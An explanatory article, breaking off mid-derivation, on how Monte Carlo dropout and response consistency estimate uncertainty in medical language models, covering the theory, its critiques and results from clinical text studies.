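# Monte Carlo dropout and response consistency as measures of uncertainty in medical language models

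## What it means for a medical language model to be uncertain

A medical language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, that doctors or patients use for clinical questions. Monte Carlo dropout and response consistency both estimate how far to trust its answers by running it several times. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a different random set of the network's units on each run and treats variation between the runs as uncertainty. Response consistency is the degree to which a model's answers to the same question agree, whatever causes them to differ. In most work on clinical text, the differences come from random word choice rather than dropout, so it matters which kind of randomness produced a given result.

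Methods for measuring uncertainty are needed because a language model's answer does not come with a usable probability. A conventional classifier outputs a probability for each diagnosis, whereas a language model outputs sentences. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that these sentences can sound sure even when the underlying probabilities are widely spread. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) give the example of pneumonia: a 20% chance and a 90% chance have very different implications for a clinician, but the word "pneumonia" in a generated answer could stand for either.

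### How a model writes an answer

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the network takes in the question plus everything it has written so far, and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a token i with score zᵢ, the probability is

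pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. The program then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole calculation. In temperature sampling it picks at random, according to these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with four candidate tokens. Theirs are actions in a customer-support system. With diagnoses in their place, the same scores give:

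| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| embolism | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| pleurisy | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| fracture | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The probability that two independent runs pick the same token is the sum of the squared probabilities in a column. That is 76% at a temperature of 0.5, 47% at 1 and 32% at 2. The scores are identical in all three cases, so the model's medical knowledge has not changed. A confidence measure based on agreement between runs therefore partly reflects the temperature setting.

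A small difference can also grow. Once one run has written "embolism" and another "pneumonia", every later token depends on a different text.

The alternative to sampling is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so, in principle, produces the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the results as generic and often repetitive, and name sampling as the most common method for large models. On a commercial service, even greedy decoding varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load. The number of requests the server processes together affects the order in which it adds numbers, and because of rounding, a different order can give a different result. Researchers also can't always choose the temperature. An error message in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5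 models* shows that one model in that family accepts only the default value of 1.

### Dropout as a training method

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, proposed dropout as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout sets each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) to zero with probability one half. A unit then can't depend on particular other units being present, so training pushes it towards a feature that helps in many combinations. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network of this type had been 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers, together with a limit on the size of the weights, cut that to about 130. Also dropping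 a random fifth of the input pixels cut it to about 110.

Hinton and colleagues also described dropout as a way to average many networks with little computation. A layer of N hidden units contains 2ᴺ possible sub-networks, one for each choice of which units to keep, and they all share the same weights. After training, they put every unit back and halved the outgoing weights, since twice as many units were now active. The output of one pass through this full network was very close to the average output of many sub-networks.

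Dropout normally stops when training ends. Hydari and Iqbal note that standard software runs a finished model in evaluation mode, where the dropout step passes every value through unchanged. So if a medical chatbot gives two different answers to the same question in ordinary use, dropout isn't the reason. Monte Carlo dropout deliberately leaves the random omissions on when the trained network is in use.

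### Four meanings of "confidence"

Suppose a model is given a case history and answers "pneumonia", and a doctor wants to know how certain that answer is. At least four different numbers could describe its certainty.

A medical language model might give the token "pneumonia" a probability of 0.64. A doctor could also ask the same question twenty times and count how often the answer is pneumonia, which measures how stable the answer is. If the doctor asks the model to state its confidence as a percentage, it might write "95%". Estimating the probability that the answer is correct requires checking the model's answers to many similar cases and calculating the share that were right, which might be 55%.

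The doctor wants that last number, and the other three are only possible predictors of it. Token probability and stability are closely related when the answer is a single token, because the share of twenty samples that give that answer at a temperature of 1 is a noisy estimate of its probability, 0.64. The two measures diverge for longer answers. "Pneumonia", "chest infection" and "an infection of the lower lobe" split the probability among them, although a clinician might treat all three as one diagnosis, and counting agreeing answers requires a rule for when two texts agree.

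### Ignorance and ambiguity

Answers can vary for different reasons, usually divided into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. For example, a model might be trained on only a few reports of Whipple's disease, a rare bacterial infection that mainly affects the gut. Given a case that a specialist would recognise, it might then spread its probability over several more common bowel diseases.

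Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and more training would not remove it. A patient with breathlessness, a slight fever and chest pain on breathing in could have pneumonia or a clot in the lung. A perfect model given only this history would still have to divide its probability between the two. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the distribution of possible answers, which in bits is −Σ p log₂ p. An even split between two diagnoses gives 1 bit, and a 95–5 split gives about 0.29.

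Aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more information cannot reduce. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, for which no further information would improve on a forecast of 50%. Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine*, list similar examples from medicine, such as the spread of a cancer or the timing of a relapse in multiple sclerosis. But more information can resolve a lot of clinical ambiguity. A scan, for instance, may settle whether a patient has a clot. *Mind the Ambiguity* gives the example of a user who asks "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" and leaves out everything that bears on the answer. That uncertainty is irreducible only if the system has to answer the question as typed, and the system can reduce it by asking for the missing details. When Liu and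 colleagues had a system request clarification of ambiguous questions before answering, accuracy across four open models rose by an average of 9.48% over the baselines.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too crude for language models, and at least one case fits it awkwardly. A model can have learned an answer well and still word it in several valid ways. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) classes this variation as aleatoric uncertainty, but for a clinician it isn't uncertainty. A set of differing answers doesn't show which of these causes produced it.

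### Putting numbers on it

Perplexity summarises the token probabilities of a whole text. It is the inverse of their geometric mean, or one divided by the Nth root of the product of the N probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. Lower values mean a more predictable text, but the averaging can hide an improbable token. A ten-token recommendation has a perplexity of only 1.32 if nine tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the tenth, the name of the drug, has a probability of 0.1.

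Perplexity doesn't measure whether an answer is right. To assess that, a researcher needs a set of answers marked correct or incorrect, and can then use them to test any confidence score in two separate ways.

One test of a confidence score is discrimination, which is how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.4, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

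The other is calibration, the agreement between a stated probability of being right and the observed share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If a model gives five answers with 90% confidence and three are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.3. If it gives another five with 60% confidence and three are right, the gap is zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The result depends on how the user draws the bins. A wildly wrong prediction may be the one that matters most in a clinic, but *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that it may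 barely change the ECE.

A confidence score can do well on ECE and still do no better than chance on AUROC. A model that attaches "90%" to every answer and gets 90% of them right has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence is accurate on average, but right and wrong answers get the same score, so the score can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Gao and colleagues tested whether token probability could stand in for pre-test probability, a clinician's estimate of how likely a disease is before a diagnostic test result comes in. They converted the records of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B, whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or congestive heart failure. The models answered "A" for yes or "B" for no, and the relative probability of the two letters served as the estimate. All the estimates fell between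 0.323 and 0.337, and their mean AUROC for distinguishing patients with and without a disease was 0.499. Yet for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, the token-probability estimates had an ECE of 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same records. Percentages that the models stated in words discriminated no better, with a mean AUROC of 0.509.

Token probability looks like a much better measure of uncertainty on exam questions. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The probability of the chosen answer letter predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.87, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for the models' stated confidence.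 The task probably explains the difference from Gao's result as much as the models do. An exam question has one right option and supplies the facts needed to find it. Estimating a patient's risk from blood values also depends on how often similar patients turn out to be ill, and Gao and colleagues doubt that language models can estimate this.

Stated confidence has been a poor guide to correctness in other studies too. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested four models on the Chinese nursing licence examination and found that 88% to 94% of wrong answers had a confidence score of 8 or higher, as did nearly all the right ones. Newer models do better on calibration. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.063 for GPT-5 on 2,000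 exam questions, against 0.127 for the older GPT-4o. The newer models' errors are small, but with accuracy around 90%, a model could come close to them by writing "90" every time.

### What counts as correct

All of these figures depend on who or what marked the answers. Boie and Bentegeac used an answer key, which is easy to apply and leaves no room for dispute, but it can only be used to check the letter chosen, not the explanation around it. In Gao, physicians read the patients' charts and decided who had had the disease. Free text usually needs expert judgement of this kind, and two experts may disagree.

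A third standard is whether the text contains a harmful statement. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a study of explanations written for patients, looked for safety-critical errors and found almost no correlation between the models' self-assigned certainty and their accuracy (0.124 at most). The same text can pass one standard and fail another. An answer that names the right diagnosis but recommends ten times the proper dose matches the answer key, yet it could kill someone. "Please see your doctor" is harmless but gives no diagnosis. A confidence score that predicts agreement with an answer key may therefore not predict whether the answer is safe.

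Much of the appeal of response consistency is that it requires no answer key or expert. A program can ask a model the same question ten times and measure how similar the answers are before anyone knows whether they are right. If all ten answers are pneumonia, the doctor has learned that the model answers consistently, but not necessarily that the patient has pneumonia.

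## How Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty, and how well it does so

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives a mathematical argument for why variation between runs of Monte Carlo dropout should measure uncertainty. The argument starts from a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which can produce a probability close to 1 even on an input unlike anything in the training data. Training settles on a single set of weights, but many other sets would have fitted the training data about as well and might give quite different answers on that input. Gal and Ghahramani claimed that a network trained with dropout already contains some of this variation, and that running it repeatedly with dropout left on would reveal it.

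### From unknown weights to random masks

The argument treats the weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. Let ω stand for all the weights, X for the training inputs and Y for their correct labels. Before training, a prior distribution p(ω) describes which weights are plausible. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights in the light of the data:

p(ω | X, Y) = p(Y | X, ω) p(ω) / p(Y | X)

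Weights that explain the training labels well get a high posterior probability. To predict the diagnosis y* of a new patient x*, a Bayesian would average the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

Nobody can calculate this for a real network, because the denominator p(Y | X) is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Bio_ClinicalBERT, a fairly small medical network, has 108 million weights.

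Variational inference is a standard way around such integrals. It picks a simpler family of distributions, q(ω), and adjusts the member of that family until it lies as close as possible to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani's choice for q was dropout itself. In each layer the random weight matrix is

W = M · diag(z)

where M is a matrix of ordinary learned weights and z is a list of ones and zeros, the mask. Each entry of z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so p is the probability of keeping a unit and the dropout rate is 1 − p.

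Suppose a toy layer has two hidden units that both have the value 1 and feed into one output with learned weights of 2 and 3. With p = 0.5, the four equally likely masks give outputs of 5, 2, 3 and 0, a distribution with a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 3.25. Ordinary use of the network relies on Hinton's shortcut of keeping every unit and halving the weights, which also gives 2.5 but doesn't give the variance.

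The next step is to make q close to the posterior. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of log(q / posterior), which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Minimising it amounts to minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is large when the weights explain the training labels badly. It is another integral, but a program can estimate it by drawing one random mask for each training example and computing the prediction error with that mask, which is what dropout training does anyway. The second term is a penalty for straying from the prior. If the prior is a bell curve around zero, this penalty is approximately proportional to the squared size of the learned weights. Engineers routinely add such a penalty to stop weights from growing, under the name of weight decay. Putting the two together gives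 the familiar loss for a network with dropout:

(1/N) Σₙ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Σᵢ (‖Mᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖²)

Here N is the number of training examples, E is the prediction error, b stands for the constants that each layer adds, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. Under this interpretation, training a network with dropout and weight decay also fits an approximate posterior, which can be used without retraining the network.

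The equivalence holds only if λ matches the assumed prior and noise level, and Gal and Ghahramani derive it for networks with dropout before every weight layer. Strictly, such a network approximates a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions built up in layers.

Prediction is then simple. q takes the place of the posterior, and an average over T random masks takes the place of the integral:

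p̄(y* | x*) = (1/T) Σₜ p(y* | x*, ωₜ)

Each term is one stochastic forward pass, a run of the network on the same input with a fresh mask.

In one demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for predictions well beyond the period measured. With dropout off, the network confidently predicted a nonsensical value. Turning dropout on still gave a nonsensical average, but the predictions varied widely between passes, which at least indicated that the average was unreliable. The amount of variation depended on the network's design. With a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output), Gal and Ghahramani had to plot eight standard deviations instead of two to make the uncertainty visible.

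### Variance, entropy and mutual information

A set of passes can yield several different uncertainty scores, and they don't all measure the same thing.

Predictive variance is the average squared distance of the passes' outputs from their mean. For a quantity such as a blood value, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant for measurement noise. When the model outputs a probability for each of several diagnoses, each diagnosis has its own variance, and a common choice is to average them.

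Predictive entropy, H(p̄), is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It is high whenever the average is undecided, for whatever reason.

Mutual information separates two of those reasons. It is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

The subtracted term measures uncertainty within each pass, and the remainder, the mutual information, measures disagreement between passes. Researchers usually interpret the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. In the literature on classifiers, mutual information is often called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

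Over four passes, a network that diagnoses pneumonia might output probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for one patient, and 0.5 every time for another.

| | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of one pass | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Predictive variance | 0.16 | 0 |

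The mean and the predictive entropy do not distinguish the two patients, but the individual passes do. The first patient's passes give conflicting predictions, each with fairly high confidence, which suggests that the training data were not enough to determine the answer. The second patient's passes all give roughly even odds. If the usual interpretation is right, more training cases like the first patient's would help, while the second patient needs another test.

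*Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (Holm, Wright and Augenstein, 2022) includes a cruder score called dropout entropy, which records only the top class in each pass and takes the entropy of those counts. This is similar to counting how often a chatbot repeats an answer, and both measures ignore how probable the model found each answer. If fifty passes all give pneumonia a probability of 0.51, pneumonia is the top class every time and the entropy is zero.

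All these scores are estimates from a limited number of passes. In the first patient's case the passes have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the mean of 20 passes would have a standard error of 0.4/√20, or about 0.09. With 1,000 passes it would be about 0.013. Extra passes only bring the estimate closer to the value q implies, which may be far from the posterior's value if q approximates the posterior poorly.

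### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Researchers have disputed whether q is a poor stand-in almost since the method appeared. Osband (2016), in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, objected that the variation between passes does not necessarily shrink as data accumulate, although epistemic uncertainty by definition should.

The uncertainty of a simple Bayesian estimate shrinks as data accumulate, as it should. Suppose half the patients with a certain finding turn out to have pneumonia, and nothing was known about the proportion beforehand. A formula in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) gives the estimated proportion a standard deviation of about 0.14 after 10 patients and 0.016 after 1,000.

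The toy layer behaves differently. If each unit contributes wᵢ to the output on average, the variance between passes is

((1 − p) / p) Σ wᵢ²

This formula does not include the number of training examples. If the average contributions stay the same (1 and 1.5 in the example), the variance stays at 3.25 no matter how many patients the hospital adds. Lowering the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.1, however, cuts the variance to 0.36, even with the weights rescaled to keep the mean prediction at 2.5. An engineer who chooses the dropout rate for accuracy therefore also sets the variance that is reported as uncertainty.

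The reply to Osband is that the dropout rate shouldn't be chosen freely. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, the keeping probabilities are parameters of q, like the matrices M, so training could fit them to the data too. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) trained networks this way, and in their experiments epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. I think this repairs the method more than it rebuts Osband, since it answers the objection only for networks whose dropout rates are learned.

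In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) found two faults in the mathematics. One concerns a variant called Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by continuous random noise instead of switching them off. The prior that this variant implies has infinite total probability, so the posterior it is supposed to approximate may not exist. The other concerns ordinary on/off dropout. Its q puts a lump of probability on weights of exactly zero, but a bell-curve prior gives any single exact value a probability of zero. The KL divergence between the two is therefore infinite whatever the learned weights are, so it cannot be minimised. Gal and Ghahramani's full derivation avoids this by replacing each lump with a very narrow bell curve. The divergence still grows without limit as the curve narrows, but the part that grows does not depend on the learned weights, so omitting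 it leaves a usable loss. Hron and colleagues showed that a modified divergence justifies this step. The training procedure can stay the same, but it minimises the modified divergence instead of the standard measure of closeness to a posterior.

A further objection is that, even within the Bayesian framework, dropout may approximate uncertainty poorly. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, considered a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. With dropout on the hidden units, the variance between passes is a sum of squared unit outputs with positive coefficients. Each square is a convex function of the input, so the sum is convex too, and the variance at any point between two inputs can't exceed the larger of the variances at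 those inputs. Suppose such a network learns from the records of young children and of people over 70, and the passes agree closely in both groups. Then they must also agree closely about a patient of 40, even though the network has no data on such patients. Exact Bayesian inference did not show this defect in Foong's experiments. The main reply is that medical language models are deep, and deeper networks can in principle express the missing uncertainty. But Foong and colleagues found that similar failures could persist in deeper networks after training.

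*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc et al., 2021) compared the method with the exact posterior on problems simple enough to have one. Dropout's predictive distribution could give zero probability to the true model, and its multiple peaks came from the masks rather than the data. The toy layer has the same flaw on a small scale because it can output 0, 2, 3 or 5, but never 2.5, its best estimate. One could answer that a network with thousands of units has so many possible outputs that the gaps hardly matter, and that most users only want the mean and variance. Gal and Ghahramani expected many peaks and described the mean and variance as only a glimpse of the distribution.

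The more general defence is that Monte Carlo dropout may work in practice even if the variation between passes is not a posterior variance. The variation might still be larger for wrong answers than for right ones, and averaging many sub-networks might still help, as Hinton and colleagues found for accuracy before anyone gave dropout a Bayesian reading. Without the theoretical guarantee, each use needs its own test. Grefsrud and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout and five other methods on artificial two-class data with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary cases, but none of the neural-network methods gave uncertainties that consistently rose for inputs far from the training data, the situation that originally motivated Monte Carlo dropout.

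### Does disagreement between passes find the errors?

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test on clinical text in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*. Their networks are encoders, which classify documents but do not generate text. The three larger tasks were to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would die, to choose one of 363 diagnoses for an outpatient visit, and to assign any of the 50 most common ICD-10 disease codes to a hospital stay. For each document, the team ran 20 passes with every dropout layer switched on.

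They then set aside the most uncertain documents, up to half of the total, and measured how much the network's performance on the rest improved. On their scale, 0 means the score did no better than setting documents aside at random, and 1 means it did as well as a perfect uncertainty score.

| Uncertainty score | Death in hospital | Outpatient diagnosis | ICD-10 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, dropout off | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
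| Highest average probability, 20 passes | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Variance, 20 passes | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Mutual information, 20 passes | 0.49 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Distance from training documents | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Best combined method | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Monte Carlo dropout ranked first on the prediction of death. On outpatient diagnoses, averaging the passes helped a little, but the two scores that measure disagreement between passes did worse than a single ordinary run. On ICD-10 codes, all three dropout scores did worse than chance. The distance score in the table compares the network's internal representation of a document with those of its training documents, and the combined methods mix such a distance with the ordinary probability. Neither the distance score nor the combined methods need repeated passes.

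Vazhentsev and colleagues do not explain the failure on ICD-10 codes, but the scoring may contribute to it. A stay has about five correct codes on average, and the performance measure for this task, F1, gives no credit for correctly leaving a code out. The passes have more chances to disagree on records with many correct codes, but these records also contain most of the correctly predicted codes. Setting them aside could therefore lower F1 even if disagreement is a reasonable sign of difficulty.

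Dropout's success on the death-prediction task also calls for some caution, because at least one of the baseline figures must be wrong. With only two possible outcomes, the highest probability and the entropy of a single run must rank the patients in the same order, yet the study reports 0.38 for the first and −0.27 for the second. If the 0.38 is wrong, the true advantage of dropout could be larger or smaller than it looks.

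The team also looked for signs of depression or anxiety in five small collections of texts, each covering between 190 and 557 people. Most scores were close to zero and varied widely from one training run to the next. Uncertainty scores clearly worked on only one collection, essays by people with and without depression, where a single run scored 0.53 and the dropout scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.43.

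### Better calibration without better ranking

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, tested Monte Carlo dropout on exam questions with four options. They used 15 passes and a dropout rate of 0.2, and compared the result with temperature scaling. This method divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on a separate set of questions so that the stated confidence fits the observed accuracy. It uses the same T as the softmax formula for sampling, but here nothing is random. The networks, PubMedBERT and BioBERT, had learned from one set of medical exam questions, MedMCQA, and also faced a second, MedQA, based on the US licensing examination. The expected calibration errors were:

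| Network and questions | Dropout off | Temperature scaling | Monte Carlo dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, MedMCQA | 0.255 | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| BioBERT, MedMCQA | 0.317 | 0.085 | 0.163 | 0.021 |
| PubMedBERT, MedQA | 0.325 | 0.094 | 0.171 | 0.046 |
| BioBERT, MedQA | 0.410 | 0.162 | 0.253 | 0.084 |

Dropout greatly improved calibration, though temperature scaling, which needs only one run per question, did better on its own in every row. Dropout helped because averaging passes that disagree gives a less extreme prediction, as with the patient whose passes of 0.9 and 0.1 averaged to 0.5. These networks were badly overconfident (PubMedBERT got fewer than half of the MedMCQA questions right), so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have brought it closer to their accuracy. On a third set of questions, PubMedQA, the networks were already well calibrated,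 and dropout brought no consistent benefit.

Dropout lowered the confidence scores but did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Hossain and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and measured the error rate as they accepted more of them. In three of the four combinations, their full method was statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary network on this measure, and in the fourth it was slightly worse. An ensemble of separately trained networks ranked the PubMedQA answers best, but an ensemble of five needs about five times the parameters of a single network.

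The same study directly tested Osband's point about the dropout rate by varying the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 without retraining the networks. Higher rates gave better calibration but worse ranking and fewer confident answers. Gal and Ghahramani's argument also assumes the same dropout rate at test time as in training, and at most one of the tested rates can have met that condition.

Hossain and colleagues altered 300 questions in various ways to see whether confidence would fall. An irrelevant distraction lowered it by 0.051 on average, and a contradictory symptom by 0.033. Changing a number, such as a laboratory value or a vital sign, raised it by only 0.001, although the chosen answer changed in 14% of cases. If a network fails to detect an implausible dose with one dropout mask, it will probably fail with most of the others too, so the passes will agree.

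### Uncertainty scores that nobody checked against errors

Other clinical systems use Monte Carlo dropout as a safety feature without showing that it catches mistakes. In *CLIN-LLM*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2026) trained BioBERT to choose among 24 diseases from a description of symptoms. They had 1,200 cases, 50 for each disease, and used 240 of the 1,200 for validation. The system computes the variance over T passes and refers a case to an expert if the variance exceeds a threshold. It referred about 18% of cases, and its accuracy was 98%. The article does not give the value of T or explain how the system combines the variances for the 24 diseases into one score.

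More importantly, Hasan and colleagues do not report whether the referred cases were the ones the system got wrong. An accuracy of 98% on 240 cases means about five errors, and an 18% referral rate means about 43 referrals. Even if the referrals included every error, the system had diagnosed roughly 38 of the 43 patients correctly. If the variance carried no information, the referrals would have included about one error by chance. The published figures are consistent with either possibility, and with anything in between.

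Another of their results is worrying if taken at face value. They report that precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, stayed at about 98% at every confidence threshold, and they present this as a sign of reliability. But a useful confidence score should make precision rise as the threshold rises, because the less confident predictions that drop out should contain more of the errors. A flat line means that confident and unconfident predictions were right equally often. (This confidence is a different score from the variance that triggers referrals, so the variance might still do better.)

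Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of NLP machine learning models with human physicians*, used far more passes, 1,000 for each input, to compare two networks. Each network used a summary written before an operation to assign the patient to one of four classes on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of physical health. The training set held 593,510 cases and the test set 460. ClinicalBigBird, which can process longer documents, had lower uncertainty than BioClinicalBERT and a somewhat higher average AUROC (0.915 against 0.899). However, the article does not report whether either network's uncertainty was higher for the patients it misclassified.

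Yoon and colleagues also divide the uncertainty in an unusual way. They add noise to the input on each pass, and call the entropy of the averaged probabilities aleatoric and the variance between passes epistemic. But the entropy of the average includes disagreement between passes. For the patient with passes of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, they would label the full 1 bit as aleatoric, although 0.53 bits come from that disagreement.

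A better test would have been to check whether the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was higher for patients the specialists disagreed about. The article does not make this comparison, although its data would have allowed it. Five anaesthesiologists classified each of the 460 patients independently, and they often differed, with an agreement score of 0.743 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On average, they put a third of the patients who belonged in class II into class I. When specialists disagree about the same summary, the ambiguity probably lies in the summary or the scale, so a good measure of aleatoric uncertainty should be high for those patients.

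### How many passes, and at what cost

These studies use from 15 to 1,000 passes, and the number seems to make little difference across most of that range. Hossain and colleagues found stable calibration results from about 10 passes. Holm and colleagues classified non-medical texts such as news articles and reviews. The accuracy of one of their networks (measured by F1) rose from 0.821 with one pass to 0.862 with 10, then stayed between 0.854 and 0.862 up to 1,000 passes.

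Gal and Ghahramani pointed out that the passes can run in parallel, so in principle the answer takes no longer than with a single pass. On the hardware in Hossain's study, 5 passes took about as long as one (33 milliseconds against 32), but 10 took 60 milliseconds and 50 took almost 300. These delays are small for a classifier with 108 million weights, but a large language model has to repeat the calculation for every token it writes, so extra passes delay it more.

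Holm and colleagues doubted that Monte Carlo dropout was worth the extra computation. On five text datasets, dropout with 50 passes was about as good as the ordinary softmax probability at identifying uncertain cases, and at least ten times slower. When they added random noise to the inputs, the ordinary probability became badly overconfident and dropout did better. They applied dropout only to the last part of the network, which saves time but departs from the method's derivation. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropout beat the ordinary probability only when all dropout layers were on, so Holm's comparison may underestimate the full method.

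### Why a fixed list of classes matters

All of these systems choose from a list written in advance, which might contain two outcomes, four exam options, 24 diseases or 363 diagnoses. Every pass assigns a probability to each entry, and the formulas work because the entries stay the same from pass to pass. To average the probability of a pulmonary embolism over 20 passes, a program adds up the 20 probabilities for that entry and divides by 20. The formulas for variance, entropy and mutual information also use these probabilities, matched by entry across passes.

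Free text has no such columns. Different passes can word the same diagnosis differently or name none, so someone must decide how to turn the texts into numbers before a program can average them. The lists also define what counts as an error, so Vazhentsev and Hossain could check their scores against thousands of known answers.

Neither team applied Monte Carlo dropout to a large language model. Vazhentsev and colleagues left such models to future work. Hossain and colleagues included one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for comparison, but they sampled its answers repeatedly instead of using dropout.

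## What happens when dropout is left on in a text generator

At each step, a text generator chooses from the same vocabulary on every pass, so a program can compute the variance or mutual information of the next token just as it would for a list of 24 diseases. Comparing passes becomes difficult from the second token on, because two passes may already be continuing different texts.

In the earlier temperature example, "pneumonia" had the highest score, 2.5. The last layer of the network computes each score as a weighted sum of hidden units. Suppose one unit contributes 1.5 to the score for "pneumonia" and nothing to the others. If dropout removes that unit, the score for "pneumonia" falls to 1.0. Dropout also scales up the surviving units slightly to keep the average the same, but this example ignores that. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "pneumonia" drops from 0.64 to 0.28, and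 "embolism" becomes the most probable token at 0.40.

Even greedy decoding would now choose "embolism". The dropped unit may be active again for the next token, but "embolism" stays in the answer, so the advice that follows may be about blood thinners instead of antibiotics. At a step where one token has nearly all the probability, however, dropping many units may not change which token is chosen.

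Dropout can also act on attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use information from earlier tokens. A dropout mask there might block attention to the words "swollen calf" in the case history, the main evidence for a clot.

### One mask per answer or one per token

The variational argument for Monte Carlo dropout treats every mask as a different network. To sample an answer from one of these networks, a program has to draw a mask and keep it until the answer is finished. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, give the corresponding formula for the probability of a whole answer y. With q(ω) as the distribution over weights, it is

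p(y | x) = ∫ Πₜ p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x, ω) q(ω) dω

The same weights ω apply to every token. If the program draws a fresh mask at each token, the integral moves inside the product:

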